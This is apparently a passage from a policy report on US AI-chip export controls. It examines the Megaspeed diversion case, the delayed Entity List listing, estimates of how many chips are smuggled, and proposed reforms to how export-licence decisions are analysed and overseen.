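A physical count would be much better evidence. Megaspeed said on 12 November that an American law firm would inventory its processors and check its compliance with export controls. If the firm published serial numbers, BIS could compare them with Nvidia's sales records and inspect the processors in person. Once the count is finished, Megaspeed will no longer be able to cite the lack of an audit as a reason for silence. It could still say that its lawyers had advised against publishing during a criminal investigation, which would be ordinary advice.

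### The joint statement and the reports it disputes

The departments said they wanted to "address inaccurate information" in public reporting, but did not identify any errors. Their account differs from the Times's mainly in what a reader would infer about why the case moved forward.

According to a Times report summarized in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Teter wrote to the investigators in August 2025 that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The investigators declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the rules. Some officials still thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke procedure and might taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its investigation and took over the case.

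The departments wrote only that Justice took the lead "following this enforcement action", meaning the June inspection. That is true whether the handover came a week or six months later, and whether or not an email prompted it. They mentioned neither Kessler nor the email. Readers of the joint statement would think a good inspection had led naturally to a criminal case, while readers of the Times would think Nvidia's lawyer had prompted the transfer. Both could be partly right. The dated request from Justice to Commerce would show which event came first and probably what reason Justice gave.

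The Times's account is also milder than the word "halted" suggests. According to Slashdot's extract, agents often talk to companies about their cases, and it was the use of their superior's name that alarmed these agents. The people quoted said officials moved the case to protect it. A criminal investigation can also lead to prison sentences, which BIS cannot impose. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) goes further and reports that investigators had to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The outlet is little known, and its claim fits poorly with the Times's account, in which Kessler told staff to carry on as normal.

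The handover could have slowed the flow of information even if everyone acted properly. Prosecutors who use a grand jury must generally keep its proceedings secret, so the officials who decide on listings might have learned less about Megaspeed after the transfer. It is not publicly known whether a grand jury was involved. Singapore reportedly had a similar difficulty. It asked for help in September 2025, around the time of the handover, and later said it had received "limited information or assistance". Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that his government was still in discussions with the Americans.

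Scott Bessent's complaint was about the listing. He told CNBC on 13 November that Treasury, "War" (the administration's name for Defense), the Trade Representative and State had all wanted a listing, but "Commerce has the pen". Commerce did not immediately respond to Fortune, which published Rogelberg's article. A spokesperson had already told the Times that the department was "aggressively enforcing its rules", and the joint statement four days after Bessent's interview praised its "excellent work" under Howard Lutnick. Both statements were about the investigation, and neither explains why the listing took so long. Trump came closer to an explanation on 16 November, when he said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

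### How a listing could wait when most departments wanted it

Commerce has only one vote on the End-User Review Committee, which adds companies to the list by majority. The Trade Representative, whom Bessent counted among the supporters, has no seat on the committee, and Treasury does not always take part. The Energy Department's position is not publicly known. If State and Defense voted for the listing, Commerce voted against it, and Treasury would have supported it, the result would have depended on whether Treasury took part and how Energy voted.

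| Does Treasury take part? | Energy's vote | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | For | 3 to 1 | Megaspeed is listed |
| No | Against | 2 to 2 | The matter goes to a higher committee |
| Yes | For | 4 to 1 | Megaspeed is listed |
| Yes | Against | 3 to 2 | Megaspeed is listed |

Commerce could at best have tied any of these votes, and a tie sends the case to more senior officials within weeks. So a delay of many months probably means that the committee never voted, or that it voted and no action followed.

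This could have happened in several ways. The supporters may have argued for a listing in meetings without formally proposing one. A department may have submitted a proposal that the Commerce official who chairs the committee did not circulate, so the 30-day deadline for a vote never started. All the members may have agreed to postpone the vote, perhaps to help the prosecutors. Or the committee may have approved the listing and BIS may not have published the notice. Bessent's remark about the pen best fits an uncirculated proposal or an unpublished notice. If nobody formally proposed a listing, that would be embarrassing for him, since Treasury's allies on the committee could have forced a vote and did not.

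Someone above the committee may also have settled the question. In a rule that listed other companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) wrote that the committee made "all decisions" to add them, but in a later notice it wrote that the committee "generally makes decisions" about the list. The word "generally" is weak evidence of a change, but it is worth asking who decides in the remaining cases.

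### How much Megaspeed matters among all diverted chips

No one knows how many controlled chips have reached China illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the best-known estimate. It is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months.

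Assuming that each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, makes these figures easier to compare with Megaspeed's imports and the two large criminal cases described earlier. Actual prices varied a good deal, so the conversions are rough.

| What the figure covers | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| All smuggling to China in 2024 (Grunewald and Fist's median) | $5.6 billion | 140,000 |
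| Sales in China over three months of 2025 (Financial Times) | At least $1 billion | 25,000 |
| Megaspeed's imports to November 2025, wherever they went (Bloomberg) | At least $4.6 billion | 115,000 |
| Chips that Megaspeed and a subsidiary reportedly shipped to China (The Information) | At least $7.5 billion | 188,000 |
| Servers allegedly sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 (March 2026 indictment) | At least $510 million | 13,000 |
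| Exports and attempted exports in the Texas case (guilty pleas) | At least $160 million | 4,000 |

Megaspeed is the largest single suspected case of diversion in the public debate, and it would account for a large part of all smuggling during those years if it diverted everything it imported. An analyst's view of how much it diverted, if anything, can therefore change a national estimate by tens of thousands of chips. Even so, all its known imports amount to only about a fifth of the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 under BIS licences.

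The total is so uncertain because analysts have to infer what smugglers hide. One method is to add up the known cases and divide by the share that has come to light. Suppose prosecutors and reporters have documented 20,000 diverted chips in a year. The total is 40,000 if they found half of the diverted chips, but 400,000 if they found one in twenty. Analysts can learn almost nothing from the known cases about which share is right, so two careful analysts can differ tenfold.

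A second method is to compare a country's imports with the chips in its data centres. If Malaysia imported 200,000 chips and surveyors found 170,000, 30,000 would be missing. But a 10 percent error in the survey is 17,000 chips, so the true number could be anywhere from 13,000 to 47,000. Some of the missing chips would also be in warehouses or on their way to a lawful buyer in another country. A third method takes the chips that laboratories in China seem to be using and subtracts those they could have bought legally, but this easily goes wrong, as the guesses about DeepSeek's chip stock show.

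Analysts also count different things. Some include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and some count a server twice because two newspapers described the same shipment. The joint statement mentions 17 defendants in six investigations and "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors", but these are allegations in cases that investigators chose to pursue, so they reflect enforcement more than the total amount of diversion.

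### Rival explanations for the delay

The fact that best distinguishes between the explanations is that Megaspeed was one of many companies BIS did not list during those 13 months. Faisal relays a Reuters report that Megaspeed's listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. Rogelberg cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 firms, including DeepSeek.

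Trade diplomacy would produce this pattern. The pause began around the time of the truce with China in the autumn of 2025, when BIS also suspended the Affiliates Rule. If Lutnick's reported fear of reviving the trade war was the reason, he may have known all about Megaspeed and judged the truce more important, which would be a choice about risk rather than a distorted assessment. But diplomacy after October can't account for the first part of the delay, because BIS was still adding companies in September 2025, three months after the inspection and Nvidia's "no sell" decision.

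Staff shortages are a poor explanation for the pause as a whole. Losing a fifth of its staff would probably reduce BIS's listings but not stop them. If the bureau normally published additions every two months and its losses halved that rate, it would publish about three rounds in 13 months. The chance of it publishing none would be about 4 percent if the rounds came at random. Staff shortages could more easily have delayed the Megaspeed file in the summer of 2025, when the wait was only a few months.

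Deference to the criminal investigation would explain why action on this company in particular had to wait, because prosecutors often prefer that a suspect not learn how much the government knows. But agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, so the company already knew it was under investigation. Bessent's account, if accurate, also means that several departments saw no reason to wait. And BIS went ahead in November 2026 while the investigation was still open. Press coverage may have made secrecy pointless by then, but the departments did not give this reason in their joint statement, although it would have been a respectable defence of the delay.

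The case for company influence depends mostly on timing, because Nvidia contacted Kessler and the investigators before Commerce stopped work. Axios, in a report Rogelberg also cites, described Lutnick as spending months "undoing" efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable. But the investigators refused the meeting, and the contact led to a criminal inquiry. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so by August a listing would have cost it little in direct sales. Lawmakers have asked, however, whether the "no sell" decision covered Megaspeed's affiliates. Favouritism towards one Nvidia customer would not explain why BIS stopped listing everyone else. A general wish to protect American chip sales might explain it, but would be hard to distinguish from trade diplomacy, because both lead officials to avoid new restrictions on China.

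If filtering were the main cause, the people who could have listed Megaspeed would have lacked the evidence. That is possible for the second half of 2025, when the file was moving between departments, but much less likely by the middle of 2026. By then a memo had reportedly gone to senior officials, and at least three departments on the committee wanted to list the company. Lutnick may still have received a weaker version of the evidence than Bessent did, but no one has suggested this.

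Trade diplomacy therefore fits the long pause after October 2025 better than the alternatives, while a mixture of deference and ordinary slowness probably explains the months before it. No named official has confirmed either explanation. New evidence does not seem to have ended the delay, since, apart from the transfer to the Justice Department, the latest investigative step in the joint statement dates from June 2025. BIS filed the listing about two weeks after the case became a public scandal and ten days after Bessent complained on television.

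### What Lutnick's testimony could settle

The Senate Banking Committee had planned to question Lutnick and Huang together on 10 December 2026. Lutnick agreed and then withdrew, and the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him. *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Scott also told the Commerce Department to preserve documents about Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server manufacturer Supermicro. Lotz (2026) reports the compromise in *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors*. Lutnick is now due on 17 December for a sworn, transcribed interview, where he looks forward to "clearing the air", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*. Huang answered lawmakers' questions on 1 and 3 December, and EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony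 Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026) puts the two sessions with Nvidia executives at about 25 hours.

Congress is the body most likely to establish why the listing took so long. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department was not investigating Lutnick, according to EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026). He also said the department had "absolutely" no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime, as ABC News' *Blanche* (2026) reports. Prosecutors would have little reason to examine the committee's procedure anyway, since a slow listing is not an offence.

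The most useful questions have short answers that documents can confirm. Senators could ask when a department first proposed listing Megaspeed, when the chair circulated the proposal, how each department voted, and whether Justice ever asked Commerce to hold off. If the proposal sat uncirculated for months, that would show that the delay arose inside Commerce. A written request from Justice to hold off would largely vindicate Commerce, and a unanimous agreement to postpone would spread the responsibility to the departments that Bessent said were in favour. Senators could also ask what Kessler had discussed with Nvidia before August 2025, and what Lutnick had read about Megaspeed by the time he argued against new restrictions.

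A closed interview is better than a hearing for this kind of detail, because staff can follow up on evasive answers and witnesses can discuss some sensitive material. The public will learn less from it unless the committee releases the transcript. Lutnick probably cannot say whether Megaspeed's chips are in China, since determining that requires the results of the June 2025 inspection and a count of the servers. He could also properly refuse to discuss an open criminal case.

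## Ways to reduce distortion

Howard Lutnick's interview may show what information he had about Megaspeed. Most proposed reforms would change what a Secretary reads before deciding. They differ greatly in cost and in how well anyone has tested them, and each addresses only some faults. For instance, a better way of writing probabilities doesn't help if the Secretary never sees the report because it stays in another department's computer system.

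### Stating probabilities, sources and dissents

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether a plan to invade Cuba would work. They put the odds at roughly 30 percent but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean better odds, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues recount in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019).

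American intelligence agencies now have a common standard meant to prevent such misreadings. It grew out of a 2004 law passed after the September 11 attacks and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which contained unexplained statements of confidence, according to National Intelligence University. The standard, a directive called ICD 203, requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and name the signs that would change their minds. They must also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. The text of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), ties seven verbal terms to ranges of probability, such as 20 to 45 percent for "unlikely" and 55 to 80 percent for "likely."

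BIS could borrow most of this for licence files. But each term on the verbal scale would need a number beside it, because the ranges are wide and a licence decision depends on a threshold. If the rule is to refuse buyers with more than a 60 percent chance of diverting chips, "likely" covers buyers both above and below that threshold.

Some officials object that numbers make analysts' judgements look more rigorous than they are. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues describe a test of this objection using more than 750,000 forecasts from a tournament. Rounding the forecasts to the seven official ranges raised average error by 0.5 percent for untrained forecasters and 6.1 percent for the best ones. The extra precision therefore contained information, though little of it came from untrained forecasters. The refusal threshold is the better reason for BIS to ask for numbers.

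There is less evidence that the directive as a whole improves analysis. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that the agencies never systematically tested their standards of good practice and that some of these standards may lower the quality of analysis. Compliance is also hard to check. Marcoci and colleagues found that single raters applied the standards unreliably and that it took at least three to judge a document (summarised in the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*).

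The main drawback is the time required. An extra 15 minutes on each of the 30,500 applications that BIS processed in 2025 would take about 7,600 hours, or nearly four full-time staff. BIS could reduce the added time by applying the full standard only to disputed cases and general rules.

### Scoring past forecasts

When analysts state probabilities, others can check them against what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

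Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made between 2005 and 2011. In 94 percent of cases, the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Replacing their probabilities with more extreme ones, such as 90 percent instead of 75, cut the average deviation from perfect calibration from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This correction might work less well on new forecasts because the researchers tuned it to these.

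These results may overstate the analysts' skill. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, pointed out that 96 percent of the forecasts covered less than a year, and suspected that many of the questions were easy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 3,622 forecasts, again found very good calibration and no support for easy topics as the main explanation. Both studies concern Canadian analysts, and neither shows how well BIS can predict diversion.

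The best evidence that forecasting can be improved comes from four annual tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. Five university-based teams competed. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone et al., 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events from the contest's first two years. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments during the contest in which it randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions (Mellers et al., 2014). Random assignment helps separate the effect of a method from the talent of the people using it.

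Chang, Chen and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training improved forecasting accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in every year. Volunteers who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone, and the top 2 percent kept their lead when grouped together in teams. Updating forecasts frequently was the habit that best predicted accuracy. A licensing office could copy the training cheaply, and could revise its estimate of a large buyer every few months instead of waiting for the next application.

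Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best methods beat a prediction market for intelligence analysts by 34.7 percent on 139 questions. The project and the analysts used different systems for collecting and combining forecasts, so the comparison cannot show that amateurs were better forecasters than the analysts. A popular claim about these tournaments, which appears in the 2019 chapter, goes too far in stating that amateurs using the project's methods were 30 percent more accurate than professional analysts with secret information.

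Another study concluded that the analysts' prediction market had beaten written intelligence reports. Mandel disputes this in *Too soon to tell* (2019). The reports had not stated usable probabilities, so five analysts read them and estimated what each implied. Those estimates scored 0.252 and the market 0.188 (lower is better), but the five analysts' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, scored 0.194. The reports may have scored badly partly because it is hard to extract a number from prose. That difficulty is a reason to state probabilities as numbers in the reports.

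BIS could score forecasts on questions such as whether a buyer will fail an inspection within a year, or how many AI chips Huawei will make. It would need to word the questions carefully, because a forecast as loosely worded as Jeffrey Kessler's on Huawei can be scored as either right or wrong on the same facts. About a fifth of the Canadian unit's numerical forecasts had outcomes too ambiguous to score.

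Scoring an estimate also requires knowing the outcome, and BIS rarely learns what a refused buyer would have done. Scoring only approved buyers would leave out the cases that worried reviewers most. Tetlock and Mellers add that the Brier score penalizes a missed disaster and a false alarm equally. It therefore measures the accuracy of estimates, and officials still have to choose how much risk to accept. Comparing analysts would also take time. If one analyst's scores are better than another's by 0.05 on average, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 64 questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

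### Sincere dissent, assigned dissent and red teams

A group that agrees too readily can ask someone to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters that this person is only playing a part. In one experiment, according to her account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other people but were written in advance by the researchers. Two of the supposed colleagues agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups a third, person B, argued for a high award. B's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed that B meant them, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

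*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that when participants listed their thoughts, an assigned devil's advocate had mainly led them to think of more support for their original view. A later experiment by the same researchers measured the quantity and quality of solutions. Sincere dissent did better than three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned one, one whose opinion did not, and one whose opinion was unknown.

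Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the evidence on devil's advocates mixed and notes some findings that they help groups. An assigned critic may still be better than none. Participants in the laboratory groups had no careers at stake, but in a department a sincere dissenter may suffer career harm that an assigned one avoids.

The experiments suggest that officials deciding on an H200 sale should look for an Energy or Defense analyst who actually doubts the sale before asking a supporter to argue against it. The analyst would need the full file and a chance to reply. Recruiting such analysts carries a risk seen in Team B, whose critics were sincere but all leaned the same way.

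Red teams are more useful for testing whether controls can be evaded than for testing opinions. Chung proposes that intelligence officers and BIS staff work out how Chinese buyers might get around a control and use the results to revise it. A team that fools an inspector with replica servers has found a weakness whether or not its members favour export controls. The drawback is that a written list of successful tricks would help smugglers.

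Some agencies also teach analysts to list competing hypotheses in a table and mark which evidence counts against each. Supporters expect this to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks. Yet *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites experiments that found little such bias in British analysts, some of whom may have used more sophisticated reasoning than the table allows. BIS could ask for alternative explanations without making everyone fill in the table.

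### Shared files and written reasons

Reviewers in other departments lack ready access to some licence information. BIS suggested to GAO two technical fixes: letting documents pass from BIS's system into the one the other departments use, and building a classified portal open to every reviewer. BIS's 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin a broader modernisation of its computers. That sum is small compared with the value of the licences at stake, but with wider access, more people could leak a company's secrets or expose an intelligence source.

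Chung also proposes lending BIS about ten intelligence officers, with temporary secure space from ODNI. The officers could help BIS recognize when an engineer's file and an intelligence report describe the same buyer under different names. This would not require a new law, but it would take the officers away from other work.

Written reasons would help outsiders tell whether an official overruled an assessment or never properly received it. A department that recommends denial must already explain why. An official who overrules it could be required to write two sentences, one stating whether the official accepts the department's estimate and one explaining the decision. An official who wrote "I accept the 50 percent risk because the sale supports the rare-earths agreement" would be making a policy choice, while one who wrote "I put the risk at 10 percent" would be disputing a fact and could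 be asked for evidence. No one has directly tested such a rule in export licensing, and officials might respond with stock phrases, especially if they expected the reasons to appear in court.

A record of contacts with companies would help officials check what companies tell them. It could list every meeting or call about a pending decision, including those with the under secretary and the Commerce Secretary, and the main factual claims made in each. The licence file would be the best place for the record, because an Energy Department reviewer could then answer a claim before the decision. The record would be less useful against private appeals to a president, because a Commerce Department rule cannot bind the president.

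Recusal rules remove people with a direct financial interest from a decision. They are most useful when the interest is large and others have the same knowledge. When few people understand a technology, recusal excludes scarce expertise. It also can't resolve every conflict of interest, since the government has a stake in H200 sales too and cannot recuse itself.

Staff who suspect that someone has distorted an analysis also need somewhere to report it. The intelligence agencies have an analytic ombudsman, who under ICD 203 must work independently, hold no other post in the office and keep complaints confidential except in cases such as serious misconduct. Analysts elsewhere must normally try their own agency's procedures first, but may skip them if they doubt that their identity will be protected. Barry Zulauf's 2021 finding about reluctant China specialists came from this office, which shows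 that it can uncover problems without an order as evidence. An equivalent at BIS would need to report to someone other than the official who runs licensing.

Congress could check for some of this distortion if it knew how often officials overruled each department, how long proposed listings waited for a vote, and how many applications had been pending for more than a year. Counts of approvals would not reveal it. A law of August 2025 already requires annual reports on licence applications involving certain listed companies.

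### Independent engineers, inspections and location checks

Officials get much of their information about chips from the companies that sell or use them. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo proposes a standing panel of experts and industry participants to review rule changes. Triolo is a partner at a consultancy and thinks the present controls do great damage to American firms. A panel would bring in current knowledge quickly, but its chipmakers would repeat one another's bias because they all want to sell more. BIS already consults technical advisory committees, so another panel might add little on this point.

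An independent technical office would employ its own engineers and keep them outside the licensing chain. They could test chips on real models, check whether two forecasts share one source, and send their findings to all the departments at once. In the Huawei case, they could have asked whether "a few million" meant chips or dies. Twenty engineers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. CAISI already does comparable work on models, but its heads have reportedly been removed, which shows that a separate name does not protect an office. Fixed terms for the director and a duty to publish unclassified findings would help, though staff who hoped to work for Nvidia later would still have a conflict of interest.

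More end-use checks would reduce ignorance about buyers, especially if some were chosen at random. BIS sends its inspectors to suspicious buyers, which helps catch smugglers but gives little information about how common diversion is. Suppose it chose 200 of its roughly 1,800 annual checks at random. If 20 buyers failed, the estimated failure rate among all buyers would be about 10 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Analysts could then estimate the share of cases that are detected instead of guessing it. However, inspectors would make 200 fewer visits to more suspicious addresses, and a good replica of the exported item would still pass inspection.

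Location verification could check far more servers than inspectors can visit. In one design, a trusted computer in a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the computer times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem nearer.

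In the invented Malaysian case, the closed hall with 88 servers left a 50 percent chance of diversion. If all 88 answered in time, that chance would fall to about 5 percent, assuming this would happen with 90 percent of honest buyers and 5 percent of diverting ones. A missing answer would be harder to interpret, because honest operators also switch servers off. The method does not show who is renting the chip, works poorly near a border, and fails if someone extracts the key. Chung thinks such tools can protect customers' commercial data. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025, but a smuggler would not choose to install it.

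Several bills would make parts of this compulsory or give Congress a larger role:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location verification on controlled chips and reports of suspected diversion | Introduced in both chambers in May 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block certain chip sales, much as it can with arms sales | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 |
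| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology | House passed it in January 2026 |

The Chip Security Act addresses missing evidence. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require an explanation before a sale, but it would also add another point where a sale could be blocked, and members of Congress also hear from lobbyists. The Remote Access Security Act concerns legal authority more than the quality of assessments.

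### Thresholds and decisions with a review date

Technical limits become misleading as chips and their uses change. Triolo notes that the October 2022 rules treated 16- and 14-nanometre chips as advanced when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. Triolo also cites the H20, a chip that fits the limit but defeats its purpose. Scheduled reviews could catch both kinds of error.

The reviewers would need to know what the limit is for. Triolo would move it along with the newest American designs. That makes sense if the aim is to keep China a generation behind, but much less if it is to limit China's total computing power, since enough older chips can provide a great deal of computing power. Every six months, reviewers might ask how a chip performs in training and in running models, how many China could make itself, and whether companies have designed products just below the limit. Each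 review would also invite lobbying, and buyers who expected a tighter limit would stock up beforehand.

A decision can also have a review date and a statement of what evidence would reverse it. ICD 203 similarly directs intelligence analysts to name indicators that would alter a judgement. Stating the evidence in advance lets outsiders see whether a later change in policy reflects new evidence or only politics. It also reduces room to bargain, and a rival who knows what would reverse the decision may try to bring that about. For instance, if a high estimate of Huawei's output would loosen controls, Nvidia would have reason to supply high estimates and Huawei might overstate its output.

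### An H200 memo, rewritten

An invented memo to a president in December 2025 might read: "Huawei's systems already match Nvidia's best, and it will make a few million chips next year. Selling the H200 therefore adds little risk." This closely follows the reported reasoning. The longer version below uses chip figures from estimates published by then, but its probabilities, cap and departmental positions are invented.

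| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we license up to 500,000 H200s for civilian buyers in China over 12 months? |
| Huawei's output | 1 to 2 million AI chips in 2026, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is in this range. In arithmetic they would equal 600,000 to 1.6 million H200s. |
| Effect | The sale would add 31 to 83 percent to that supply. Smaller Chinese chipmakers are not counted. |
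| Quality | Huawei's largest current system is faster than Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic but uses five times as many chips. |
| Sources | An outside analyst and press reports of Huawei's plans. Nvidia's higher forecast reuses bank and think-tank figures, so it is not separate evidence. |
| Main assumption | Beijing will let companies import the chips (60 percent). If it does not, we gain little revenue or influence. |
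| Commerce | 20 percent chance that the Chinese army uses these chips within a year. Supports the sale, to fund American research and keep sight of China's AI industry. |
| Defense | Dissents. Puts the same chance at 50 percent and would refuse above 25. |
| State | Dissents. Accepts Commerce's estimate but expects allies to loosen their own controls. |
| Reversal | Stop new licences if the June estimate of Huawei's output falls below 1 million, or if 2 percent of the chips miss location checks for 30 days. Consider a higher cap if the estimate passes 2 million and Huawei's customers no longer face shortages. |
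| Expiry | Licences end after 12 months unless renewed. |

The president can now see that Commerce and Defense disagree about a fact, which more analysis might settle, while Commerce and State disagree about policy, which only the president can settle. The president could still refuse the sale after reading the memo. Refusing would require the same evidence, and the president could reverse the triggers, for example by promising to reconsider if Huawei's output passed 2 million.

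Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, falls inside both ranges, so Huawei's output would not have triggered a reversal. The main assumption would have proved less accurate, because Beijing kept most of the chips out. Officials had reason to include that assumption even without hindsight, since Beijing had already discouraged purchases of the H20. At the June review, they would have had to ask what the policy was achieving if hardly any chips were arriving.

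### One decision-maker or many voices

A single strong decision-maker can act quickly, apply one set of aims and take the blame. Companies cannot seek a more lenient office if there is only one. But no one corrects the mistakes that this person and a small staff make.

Several reviewers can correct one another if they make different mistakes. If three departments are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. If all three rely on the same faulty report, this gain disappears. Sharing files could therefore make departments better informed but also more likely to make the same mistakes. The forecasting tournaments suggest that the benefit usually outweighs the harm, since volunteers who shared information in teams beat those who worked alone in each of four years.

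Departments can advise on a sale without each having a veto. If four departments each have a veto, decide independently, and wrongly refuse 10 percent of sound sales, only 66 percent of those sales are approved. If each also catches half of the bad sales, together they stop 94 percent of them. Someone who fears diversion far more than lost revenue might accept that tradeoff, but it is a policy choice and should be stated openly, not introduced as part of a paperwork reform. Having many advisers and one accountable decision-maker would provide most of the benefit of disagreement without adding vetoes. This still depends on the decision-maker reading the dissents, and requiring written reasons is only a modest safeguard against one who doesn't.

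Consulting more people also raises the risk of leaks. If each reader of a memo has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the risk is about 10 percent with ten readers and 33 percent with forty. Officials who expect a leak may write their dissents with newspaper readers in mind, or stop writing them. A short list of readers, including one named dissenter from each department, would limit the risk.

Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to control with a deadline. The rule that silence counts as no objection already prevents endless review. In an emergency like the one officials saw in Anthropic's Fable, they could act first and collect written views afterwards. The order could lapse after 30 days unless they had collected those views.

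### Faults and remedies

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries lose doubts and caveats | Numerical probabilities and described sources | Readers misjudge vague words; untested in licensing | Staff time |
| Forecasts are poor or out of date | Scoring, brief training and regular updates | Strong, from randomised tournaments on other topics | BIS seldom learns what refused buyers would have done |
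| Advisers agree too easily | Sincere dissenters with full access | Nemeth and colleagues; evidence on assigned critics is mixed | Leaders may pick critics of one kind |
| Reviewers cannot see relevant files | A shared system and intelligence staff at BIS | Reviewers' own accounts to GAO | More chances to leak |
| Nobody can tell overruling from distortion | Written reasons | Untested | Stock phrases and lawsuits |
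| Advice comes from people with a stake | Contact records, recusal and a technical office | Mostly theory | Salaries and lost expertise |
| Staff are afraid to object | An independent ombudsman | A few cases in intelligence agencies | Little use without real independence |
| Officials do not know where chips are | Random inspections and location checks | Sound statistics and physics; little use so far | Neither reliably shows who rents the chips |
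| Limits no longer fit the technology | Scheduled reviews | The history of the A800, H800 and H20 | Lobbying and stockpiling |
| Policy reverses without explanation | Expiry dates and reversal triggers | Untested in export control | Less room to bargain |
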